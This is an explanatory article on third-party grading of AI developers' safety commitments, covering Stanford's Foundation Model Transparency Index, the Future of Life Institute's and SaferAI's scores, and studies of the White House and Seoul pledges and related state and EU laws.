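# Third-party grading of AI companies' safety commitments and its effect on public accountability

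## What is being graded, and by whom

In third-party grading, nonprofit groups and university researchers score the developers of advanced AI systems on how they handle the risks of their products. An early example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University first published in October 2023. Several other schemes have followed, and together they cover most of the companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The grades are unofficial, and companies have no legal duty to cooperate with graders or act on low marks, so a grade's effect depends entirely on how its readers respond.

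### What graders score

Graders score what companies disclose, what they promise in writing about safety, and whether they keep their promises.

Disclosure is the simplest to check because anyone can look for whether a company has published a particular fact. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for instance, includes a question on whether companies publish their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything.

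The written promises are mostly in safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks from their models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The nonprofit METR, which studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, compares twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most centre on a conditional promise, in which the company names a capability that would make a model dangerous, commits to testing for it, and states what protections it will put in place if a model has it. Nine of the twelve also give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

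OpenAI's framework, for example, sets its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk at the point where a model gives novices (people with basic technical training) meaningful help in creating a known threat. The company commits not to release a model that has reached this threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it decides for itself what is sufficient.

A developer publishes a system card, which some companies call a model card, with a model to report how it tested that model and what it found, whereas a framework sets rules for models in general. When OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, it disclosed that versions without safeguards were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Readers can compare that finding with the threshold in the framework to see how close the company thought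 the tool was to reaching it.

System cards are one kind of transparency report, a term for any document in which a developer discloses how it built, tested, safeguarded or used a model.

Whether a company kept its word is the hardest of these matters to score from outside. Anyone can check a company's website for a framework it promised to publish, but other promises can leave almost no public evidence. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy a model), because companies rarely disclose it.

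### From pledges to legal duties

The first of these were voluntary commitments, public promises that no law required companies to make. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, pledged to the White House that they would test models before release, secure them, and report publicly on their abilities and limits. Other companies joined later. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more have since signed. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from March 2025, lists twelve signatories that had published one, and METR counted the same twelve that December. Zhipu AI, a Chinese signatory now called Z.ai, still had none in the summer of 2026. Neither set of commitments included a penalty for breaking it.

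The EU's AI Act has imposed legal duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet them. Signatories agree, among other things, to give the EU's AI Office a framework with measurable risk tiers, and the European Commission offers them simpler compliance in return. The Commission says most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed. The AI Office has also been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

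California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, made frameworks compulsory for large developers. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025), each company must publish a framework and comply with it. It must also publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

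New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and the final, amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Congress could still override both state laws with a bill like the September 2026 draft that Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

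Graders still have a role because SB 53 leaves open whether a company's approach to safety is good, which they try to assess. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must address, from danger thresholds to the company's internal use of its own models, but it sets no minimum standard for the thresholds or safeguards. A company complies by describing its approach and then following it. The law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

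### Grades, benchmarks, certificates and audits

The quickest way to distinguish a grade from other kinds of assessment is to compare the evidence each is based on.

A model benchmark measures how a model behaves on a fixed set of questions or tasks. Anyone with access to the same model can repeat the test without the company's help. The results don't show who inside the company can stop a release. Some graders use benchmarks as one input among many.

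A certification body checks a company's procedures against a published standard and issues a certificate if they conform. The best-known standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which concerns how an organisation manages its AI work. The certificate covers the procedures within a stated scope and does not rank the companies that hold it.

An audit is an examination by outsiders who have access to internal records, systems or staff. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies Illinois as the first American state to require annual audits of large AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, and the audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts, and they must assess the company's internal controls and its compliance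 with the act. The company must then post a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Legislators in California and New York considered similar requirements but dropped them before their own bills became law, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

Graders rely mainly on what the company has chosen to publish. The Future of Life Institute also uses press reports and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered in 2026. But it acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

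*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that Illinois auditors will check companies against the companies' own standards. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass easily, even though the auditors have access to its internal records. A grader can mark that framework down for being too weak, but cannot see whether the staff follow it.

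### From a company document to a headline

Several steps separate a sentence in a company's policy from a headline about the company's grade, and someone makes a judgement at each one.

Before anyone grades a company, the company decides what to publish and how firmly to commit itself. The version of xAI's framework that METR quoted in December 2025 outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize" to manage risk. A company is easier to hold to its commitments if it writes "will" instead.

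The grader then chooses its indicators, the questions or criteria it will use to score each company. SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, uses 65 criteria, all about frameworks. The Future of Life Institute uses 37 indicators in six domains, ranging from military work to whistleblowing. A company with a strong framework and a poor record on whistleblowing will therefore look better under SaferAI's scheme. The grader also needs an evidence cut-off, a date after which it ignores new information. This matters because a score applies only to the version of a document that the grader read, and the documents change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists four new versions of Anthropic's framework between February and May 2026.

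A scorer then has to convert the wording of each commitment into points. Two careful scorers could disagree about whether "may utilize" earns full, partial or no credit. SaferAI publishes a supporting quotation and its reasoning with each score, so critics can dispute a specific score. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence but keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential.

The grader decides how much each part counts toward the total. SaferAI assigns weights to its criteria. The Future of Life Institute lets each reviewer decide what matters most within a domain and then averages the domains equally, so four indicators on governance count for as much as nine on current harms. Equal weighting is also a choice, because different weights would produce a different total from the same evidence.

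Converting the total into a letter requires cut-off points. In the July 2026 index, xAI averaged 0.65 on a scale where a D- corresponds to 0.7, and it received an F. One reviewer's change of mind could easily have made up the 0.05 difference.

The journalist or editor who writes the headline makes the last choice. The same July index would support "Anthropic comes top", "No AI company scores above a C+" or "Three AI companies fail on safety". All three are accurate, but the first reads as praise and the others as a warning. Readers would need the grader's full report to learn that part of the result depended on a phrase like "may utilize".

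### The graders and their readers

The main graders differ in what they examine:

- Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much companies disclose.
- SaferAI scores the content of written safety frameworks.
- The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index twice a year, with letter grades from a panel of outside experts.
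- AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluates what companies do to avert catastrophic risks; its last update was in September 2025.
- Academic researchers have separately scored companies on the pledges they gave the White House.

METR collects and compares frameworks without grading them, and it warns that listing a document is not an endorsement of its substance.

These efforts overlap. For its domain on frameworks, the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some evidence that SaferAI supplied, although its own panel does the scoring. It also uses AI Lab Watch's record of safety research and Stanford's safety benchmarks. When two graders agree about a company, they may have relied on much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

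Most of the public learns the results from journalists, but other readers have more specific uses for them. Stelling and colleagues expect regulators to use assessments to see whether frameworks meet legal requirements and where further rules are needed. Legislators have a similar interest. California's lawmakers declared in the opening findings of SB 53 that not all developers were providing "consistent and sufficient" reporting, a claim that a side-by-side comparison can support or undermine. Investors may want to know their exposure to AI risk. Customers who build products on a company's model want to know what operational or legal risks they might inherit. A disclosure grade helps these customers only indirectly, because a company can be candid about a model that is unsuitable for their purpose.

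Current and prospective company staff are a smaller but possibly influential audience. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or their dealings with regulators. Campaigners can also use the scores to argue for compulsory rules where few companies have adopted a practice voluntarily.

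## Stanford's index of how much AI companies disclose

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) produces the Foundation Model Transparency Index with researchers from other universities, including Princeton and MIT. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The researchers score each company out of 100 on what it discloses about its main AI model, including what data it trained the model on and who uses it. Companies earn points for publishing this information, whether or not it is reassuring. The team has published three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025.

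### How the score is built

The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, divide them into three domains:

- Upstream (34 indicators): what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power, energy and money.
- Model (30 indicators): the model's design, abilities, risks and safeguards, and how the company releases it.
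- Downstream (36 indicators): who uses the model and for what, what the company forbids, and how it monitors problems after release.

The total is a plain sum, so subjects with more indicators count for more. Twelve indicators concern how a company acquired its data and nine concern computing resources. Only five concern risks, and another five concern the safeguards a company builds into the model.

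Each indicator has a definition, notes on what earns the point and an example of a sufficient answer. To earn the point for data size, for example, a company must give the amount of each type of data in suitable units, correct to one significant figure.

In April 2025 the team contacted 23 companies and asked them to report on their flagship models. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. They had four weeks to answer all 100 questions, and could request up to two more weeks. The team wrote the reports for six other companies that it considered too significant to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. For these it searched the companies' websites, technical papers and regulatory filings.

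An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 ran the same search in parallel. On average, it found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information the researchers had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material, so the researchers checked everything it found and did all the scoring themselves. The extra information suggests that a manual search of public documents can easily overlook things a company has disclosed.

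Two team members scored each of the 1,300 answers independently. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. Every company, including those that had not cooperated, then received its draft scores and had a week to give an initial response. Stanford CRFM (2025) has posted all thirteen final reports, with a short justification for each score.

The other ten companies received no score. Zhipu AI and Stability AI did not reply, and Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Some companies can therefore avoid a public score by refusing to take part, although Anthropic and xAI could not.

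### One indicator, two companies

Indicator 50 covers outside evaluation of the model before its release. To earn the point, a company must name the organisations that evaluated the model, explain the terms (such as who controls publication of the results) and disclose any payments. It can also earn the point by stating that no outsiders tested the model.

According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI gave early access to its o3 model to the American and British government institutes that test AI systems. The report also lists the specialist evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI scored 0 because it had not disclosed the terms or any payments.

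IBM scored 1 for its Granite models. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, the company states that it paid two security firms, Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer, to attack some of the models before release, and that it had no control over their results. It also gave free early access to two organisations that run public leaderboards and could choose not to have its results published there.

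Both scores follow the rule. IBM's answer lets a reader judge how independent the testing was and includes an unflattering detail about the leaderboards. But OpenAI's testers included two governments and looked for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology. Someone who saw only OpenAI's 0 and IBM's 1 might conclude that OpenAI had used no outside testers.

OpenAI and IBM both earned the point for indicator 58, which covers whether a company discloses the level of risk at which it would delay or block a release. OpenAI earned it with its Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement capabilities. IBM earned it by disclosing that it holds a release if the model averages below 0.8 on AttaQ, IBM's own set of harmful prompts. These safety policies are very different, but the index does not assess whether either is adequate.

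Small differences in wording can also determine whether a company earns a point. Indicator 1 covers how a company acquires training data. OpenAI listed public information from the internet, information from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers "provide or generate". The scorers found this unclear and gave it 0. Anthropic received 1 for a similar but more specific passage, which listed data from paid contractors, data from users who opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself as separate sources. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the passage.

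Companies can earn some points by disclosing that they don't do something. IBM earned three by stating that it had acquired no new human-written data, and so had no instructions or working conditions to describe. This is reasonable, since the absence of such data is informative. The scores for indicator 54, on whether safeguards work, are harder to defend. OpenAI earned that point by publishing test results with and without its safeguards. IBM earned it by explaining why it had not measured the difference, yet Wan and colleagues count IBM among three companies that disclose evaluations of how well their safeguards work.

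Overall, IBM scored 95 and OpenAI 35. More than half of the 60-point gap comes from the upstream domain, where IBM earned all 34 points and OpenAI earned one, for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. IBM named its largest public datasets and estimated that one of its models cost $10 million to build and took 757 megawatt-hours of electricity to train. Copyright holders, business customers and environmental researchers can use these facts. IBM Research publicises the score in *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, but such disclosures are little help in judging which company manages catastrophic risks better.

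On the safety indicators, companies disclosed more about their models' capabilities than about their risks. Twelve of the thirteen companies published results on what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk evaluations when they released the model. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability results help sell a model, while published risks could expose the company to lawsuits. Seven companies disclosed risk thresholds, but only IBM released enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, which readers need to know to tell whether a model solved a problem or remembered the answer.

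### Three editions

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Who compiled the evidence | Index team | Companies | Seven companies; index team for the other six |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

These averages look like a rise followed by a collapse, but the team changed its method between editions.

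In 2023 the researchers searched for public information and then invited companies to dispute their scores. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reused the same indicators six months later, including one on whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour. But this time companies wrote their own reports, in which they could publish facts for the first time. The 21-point rise therefore reflects new disclosures, a different way of collecting evidence and a different group of companies.

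In 2025 the team replaced most of the questions. It made several stricter because companies had been earning points for statements of little use. Under the old rules, a company could get credit for saying its language model could do "text generation". It must now list the abilities it specifically worked on in the later stages of training. To earn a point for reproducible tests, a company must now release both code and prompts.

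Other changes made points easier to earn. The team now asks for the five largest sources of each kind of data instead of every source. A company that rents computing power can earn the energy point by explaining that its supplier holds the figures. The new test is probably harder overall, but nobody has scored the same companies under both sets of rules, so the size of the difference is unknown.

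The December 2025 edition is still the latest. Some citations date it to 2026 because Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) published the paper in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that year.

### How much of the fall was real

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI announced the 2025 results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports a 17-point decline. Much of the decline came from a change in which companies the index covered.

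Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. Their average fell by five or six points, from roughly 55 to 49. The rest of the drop in the overall average came from changes in which companies were included. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined with an average of 21.5, while the five developers that left had averaged more than 60.

Even among the nine, the average fell only because Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. The average of the other seven rose slightly, because IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16. The remaining five all fell, OpenAI from 49 to 35 and Amazon, Anthropic, Google and AI21 Labs by less than ten points each. Most of the nine therefore scored lower, but by very different amounts.

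The best evidence of a real decline is information that companies used to publish and no longer do. Wan and colleagues found several examples:

- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024. In 2025 it named nobody.
- AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, as well as the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training. On the environment, it referred readers to its suppliers' sustainability programmes.
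- Meta described which behaviours it permitted, restricted and prohibited for Llama 2. It published no such description for Llama 4, and no technical report on the model either.
- OpenAI explained in its GPT-4 system card how it warned, suspended and banned users who broke its rules. The o3 system card has much less on enforcement.

Some lost points are more ambiguous. Meta disclosed in 2024 that it had trained on 16,000 chips. In 2025 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use but not the number of chips, so it lost the point despite publishing a detailed figure. Mistral lost the point for open weights because its flagship changed from a model anyone could download to a closed one. Outsiders can inspect less of the new model, but the cause was a change of business strategy.

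Wan and colleagues offer these as examples and do not estimate how many points they explain. The examples show that OpenAI, Meta and AI21 Labs withdrew particular facts, but not that the industry as a whole became 17 points less open.

### Evidence that the index changed what companies publish

The strongest evidence comes from 2024, when companies published new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Every company that had also taken part in 2023 disclosed something new. New information accounted for about half of the points earned by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer. Each answer had a field marking whether the disclosure was new. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), for example, marks IBM's figure of 2.5 trillion training tokens (short pieces of text that a model processes) as already public.

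Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used in training. Others clarified how they enforced their usage policies, or confirmed that they had not used human labour to create training data. Some also set up internal procedures for responding to the index. The team had no comparison group, but the new disclosures appeared in reports that companies had written for the index, so it is hard to see what else would have prompted them.

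The effect did not last for every company. The facts AI21 Labs withdrew in 2025 included some it had disclosed a year earlier. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%. A company that discloses something for the index does not commit to disclosing it again for its next model.

In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, compared with 25 for those whose reports the team wrote. One explanation for the gap is that writing a report leads a company to publish more, since only the company can supply details such as its organisation chart. Another is that secretive companies are less likely to volunteer to write one.

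Wan and colleagues tested the second explanation with six indicators for which the evidence must already be public, such as whether the company has released the model's weights or a change log. Writing a report should make little difference to these indicators, but companies that wrote their own reports still did better, with 4.6 points out of six against 3.5 for the others. They therefore seem to be more open in general, but this gap is much smaller than the one in total scores, where they had more than twice as many points. Participation probably explains much of the rest, although six indicators are too few to estimate its share with confidence.

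Effort also affected scores after the first scoring. In the response phase, companies clarified or corrected their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, which raised their scores by an average of 9.7 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. These changes are large for a ranking in which only seven points separated Anthropic, in fourth place, from Amazon, in sixth.

The index therefore measures both openness and the effort a company puts into its answers. That effort often makes a company more transparent, as when it spends weeks collecting its energy figures and then publishes them. But sometimes a company gains points by restating public facts in the format the scorers want. Wan and colleagues note that almost every IBM answer mirrors the format of the examples they supplied. A high score is good evidence that a company has published a lot, but a low score is weaker evidence of secrecy, especially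 if the company didn't write its own report.

The largest developers appear to have done enough to avoid the bottom of the ranking. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a very high one. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, mainly sell to other businesses, which may ask for this information before they buy. Customer demand, rather than the index, could therefore explain some of these three companies' disclosures.

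More companies now state openly what they are withholding, which may be another effect of the index. Anthropic said the information for 27 indicators was proprietary. Google acknowledged that it was withholding information on 30 and sometimes gave specific reasons. For instance, it argued that exact figures for computing power could help competitors, or people with bad intentions, work out how it builds its models. Such answers earn no points, but they make it easier for critics to dispute a company's reasons for withholding information.

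Wan and colleagues also credit the index with new disclosures about how companies protect model weights from theft. Eight of the thirteen companies earned the point for this. IBM earned it by describing the access controls that apply before it releases its weights and explaining that anyone can download them afterwards.

### The objection from open-model researchers

In October 2023, soon after the first edition appeared, Nathan Lambert, Stella Biderman and colleagues argued that the index rewarded companies for documenting commercial products and contained factual errors. Both Lambert and Biderman work on openly released models.

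The first complaint is about what should count as transparency. A research group that releases a model's weights, data and code lets outsiders examine the model themselves. But it may have no customers, and so no usage figures or enforcement statistics to publish. The original index had 35 downstream indicators, many of them about distribution, usage policies and products. In the 2025 edition, releasing the weights is worth one point, the same as publishing terms of use. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model and scored 32, while OpenAI did not release o3's and scored 35.

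However, not all of the results support the critics. The top scorer in every edition was a developer that released its model openly. In 2025 the five open developers averaged 50 and the eight closed ones averaged 35, although the gap shrinks to about four points when IBM is excluded.

Later editions dealt with only part of this complaint. The stricter rules on reproducible tests and the point for releasing training code both favour the kind of openness that researchers value. Wan and colleagues also thank Lambert and two other outside reviewers for commenting on the 2025 indicators. But the downstream domain grew from 35 indicators to 36, with new questions about products and their users. The team also excluded nonprofit and academic developers in 2025, reasoning that their practices naturally differ from those of profit-seeking companies. This avoids scoring research groups on products they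 don't have, but the index no longer shows how commercial developers compare with the most open research projects.

The team has done more to prevent factual errors. Companies can now write their own reports, and all of them see their scores before publication. Readers can check the answer and justification behind each point. Some inconsistencies remain. Wan and colleagues give Anthropic's 2025 score as 43 in one passage and 46 in another, and Meta's as both 28 and 31. The published average is correct only if the scores are 46 and 31. IBM's report lists Granite 3.3 as its flagship model but gives risk results for Granite 3.0.

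### The team's ties to the companies it scores

Kevin Klyman, the 2025 paper's second-named author, joined Google in October 2025, two months before publication. Google came fifth in the index, with a score of 41. According to the paper, the team had finalized all the scores by the time he joined, Klyman took no further part in the project, and Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, independently reviewed Klyman's contributions.

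The authors also disclose other connections. Shayne Longpre had interned at Google, Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until 2020, and Percy Liang co-founded the AI company Together AI, which the index did not score. CRFM and its parent institute have partnerships with Google and with IBM, the index's highest scorer. The authors state that these partnerships did not affect the results. Readers can test this to some extent by comparing IBM's answers with the published rules, but they cannot see how generously the team treated borderline cases in its private exchanges with each company.

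### Influence on legislation

Wan and colleagues write that two major policy efforts incorporated the first edition: the EU AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models, and the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress. This is their own account, and they do not identify which provisions came from which indicators. Legislators could plausibly find the list of questions useful whatever they thought of the scores, because each indicator already describes something a company could disclose.

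Bommasani was also one of the thirteen independent experts who wrote Europe's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The eight companies that had signed at least part of the code scored 11 points higher on average than the five that had not. Wan and colleagues do not attribute this difference to the code, because the code appeared midway through their work and penalties had not yet begun.

The AI Act has since influenced the index in turn. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the team aligned its 2025 indicators with the AI Office's template for these summaries. In 2025, companies earned only 15% of the available points for disclosing the properties of their data, and 31% for disclosing how they acquired it. Wan and colleagues expect the legal duty to raise such scores from 2026. If it does, the improvement will be better evidence of the law's effect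 than of the effect of being graded.

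## Scoring the promises made to the White House and at Seoul

The Stanford index measures what companies disclose, whether or not they promised to disclose it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method to check promises. Two of its four authors, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also work on the Stanford index. The paper scores all sixteen companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House: seven in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024. On average, the companies had publicly documented about half of what they promised. Companies that signed up at the Seoul summit in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, which is much easier to check.

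### From a three-page pledge to 30 indicators

The three-page White House document contains eight commitments but doesn't specify what a company must do to fulfil any of them. Wang and colleagues took 30 verbatim excerpts from it and turned each into a yes-or-no indicator.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models by attacking them ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
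| Protect model weights | 3 | 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

A company scores 1 on an indicator if the authors found company documents showing that it had done what the excerpt describes, and 0 otherwise. They searched company websites, technical papers and policies by hand, and used the AI search service Perplexity to find more. They ignored press reports and leaks, and their evidence cut-off was 31 December 2024.

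Two authors independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, a lower rate than in Stanford's 2025 index, and attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments. Wang and colleagues had to work with commitments that weren't written to be scored, while Stanford's team could write its own questions.

They added detailed criteria as disagreements came up, and some of these are stricter than the pledge. For example, companies promised to "work toward" sharing information with governments, but to earn the point a company must already share non-public information through a lasting arrangement. Only OpenAI and Anthropic did, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

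Companies could meet the commitment on reporting flaws either by setting up rewards for people who find weaknesses in their AI systems or by adding those systems to an existing reward programme. Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator, so Google scored 50% for extending its existing programme, although that was enough to meet the pledge. Eight of the sixteen companies did at least one of the two, so counting either option as sufficient would raise the commitment's success rate from 34% to 50%.

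### One commitment, two companies

The seventh commitment concerns research on societal risks, and its title mentions harmful bias, discrimination and privacy. In the text, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse and harmful content. They also promise to advance safety research and privacy, protect children, and manage AI's risks proactively. The first four promises became indicators. Google earned all four points and Anthropic earned two.

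| Indicator | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Empower trust and safety teams | 1: the team reviews products before launch | 0: no evidence of such a team's resources or authority |
| Advance AI safety research | 1: publishes and funds research | 1: describes several lines of research |
| Advance privacy | 1: researches privacy in AI | 0: no relevant evidence found |
| Protect children | 1: works with two nonprofits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human | 1: reports abuse material to a US child-protection centre |

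Apple, which came last overall, also scored two out of four here, for publishing safety papers and for its work on privacy. Safety research is central to how Anthropic describes itself, but the company can earn only one point for that research, the same as Apple. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which company does more about societal risks.

The choice of excerpts also affected the results. Adobe had published research on fairness in AI, but scored 0 for safety research because fairness did not count as safety. Yet the commitment's title includes research on bias and discrimination, and none of the commitment's indicators cover that part of the promise.

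A score of 1 can also be generous. Meta earned the child protection point for its partnerships with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues credited companies for constructive steps even when other conduct undermined those steps, to give every company the same baseline. They question whether commitments this broad are meaningful.

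### Which promises companies kept least

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Apple had four (13%). The average was 16 points, or 53%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Only five earned any points for it based on evidence: OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft with two each, and Amazon and Google with one each. The average score is 17% in the paper's summary but 23% in its results. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which received all three points by default because the researchers did not consider it a frontier model developer.

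The 92% score for labelling AI-generated content is inflated in the same way. Eight companies received full marks because their main models don't produce audio or images. About one in seven of all the points in the study went to companies for promises that didn't apply to them. Leaving out these points would lower the overall average to just under 50%.

No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. The criteria require a sustained programme that covers the technology's nature, abilities, limitations and impact. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but OpenAI scored 0 because descriptions of the fund mentioned only AI's abilities.

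The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI. Wang and colleagues calculate that members averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. Part of this gap comes from the scoring method, because Forum membership alone earned a company two points for sharing information.

Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed that September, at 69% against 45%. The first group had slightly more time, but Wang and colleagues think a likelier reason is that the commitments fit what those companies were already doing. If so, a high score may reflect practices that predate the pledge. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show whether signing changed any company's behaviour.

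### What a zero can mean

A score of 0 comes closest to proving a broken promise when it is on one of the seven indicators for public reporting. Companies promised to publish something only in this commitment, so a missing document is itself a failure. Google's report on Gemini, for example, described three kinds of external testing but left out the results, and Google scored 0 for reporting on adversarial testing.

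Even here, a company could object that its promise did not cover the model being scored. The July 2023 pledge applied only to models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship, and for Microsoft they chose Phi-4, a small model that Microsoft could reasonably argue the pledge did not cover.

A 0 on security may mean that a company kept its promise without publishing the evidence. IBM sells security services that detect insider threats and control access to sensitive systems. It scored 0 on all three indicators for protecting model weights because it did not clearly state that it used such measures for its own Granite models. Companies never promised to publish these details, and doing so could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so Wang and colleagues argue that others could disclose more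 without weakening their security.

Other promises are so vague that no document could show whether a company kept them. A company could publish everything it does about privacy, and readers would still disagree about whether it had "advanced" privacy. The score then depends on the graders' criteria, which the companies had not seen when they signed.

The total adds all these zeros together. An average of 53% therefore doesn't mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. The average would probably also have been higher if the companies had been able to respond. Wang and colleagues describe no response phase like the one that raised scores in Stanford's 2025 index.

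### How companies account for their promises

A year after the first pledges, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done. According to Wang and colleagues, all but Inflection replied, and Heikkilä found more progress on red-teaming and labelling than on sharing information or public reporting. At about the same time, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called adherence "patchy".

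Eight companies have also published their own accounts, in which they sometimes claim more than the evidence supports. Meta counted its public model documentation as sharing information with others, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing information that was not already public. Salesforce cited its reward programme for reporting flaws without specifying that it covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. The page makes Anthropic's claims easier to check, though it is the company's own assessment.

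Other companies may not have such a record ready. In December 2024 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asked Amazon for a statement on its AI commitments. Amazon's press office asked by email for more time because it was "still waiting on information", partly due to staff absences (Brennan Center, 2025).

Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges fit each company's business, define what counts as fulfilment, and require companies to report what they have done, for instance after six months. They note that the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse already did some of this, for example by giving Meta and Microsoft different duties. Those commitments came before the study, so they are not evidence of its influence.

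### The Seoul deadline

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records three intended outcomes, which Wang and colleagues summarise as better risk management, more accountability and enough transparency. The most concrete promise was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

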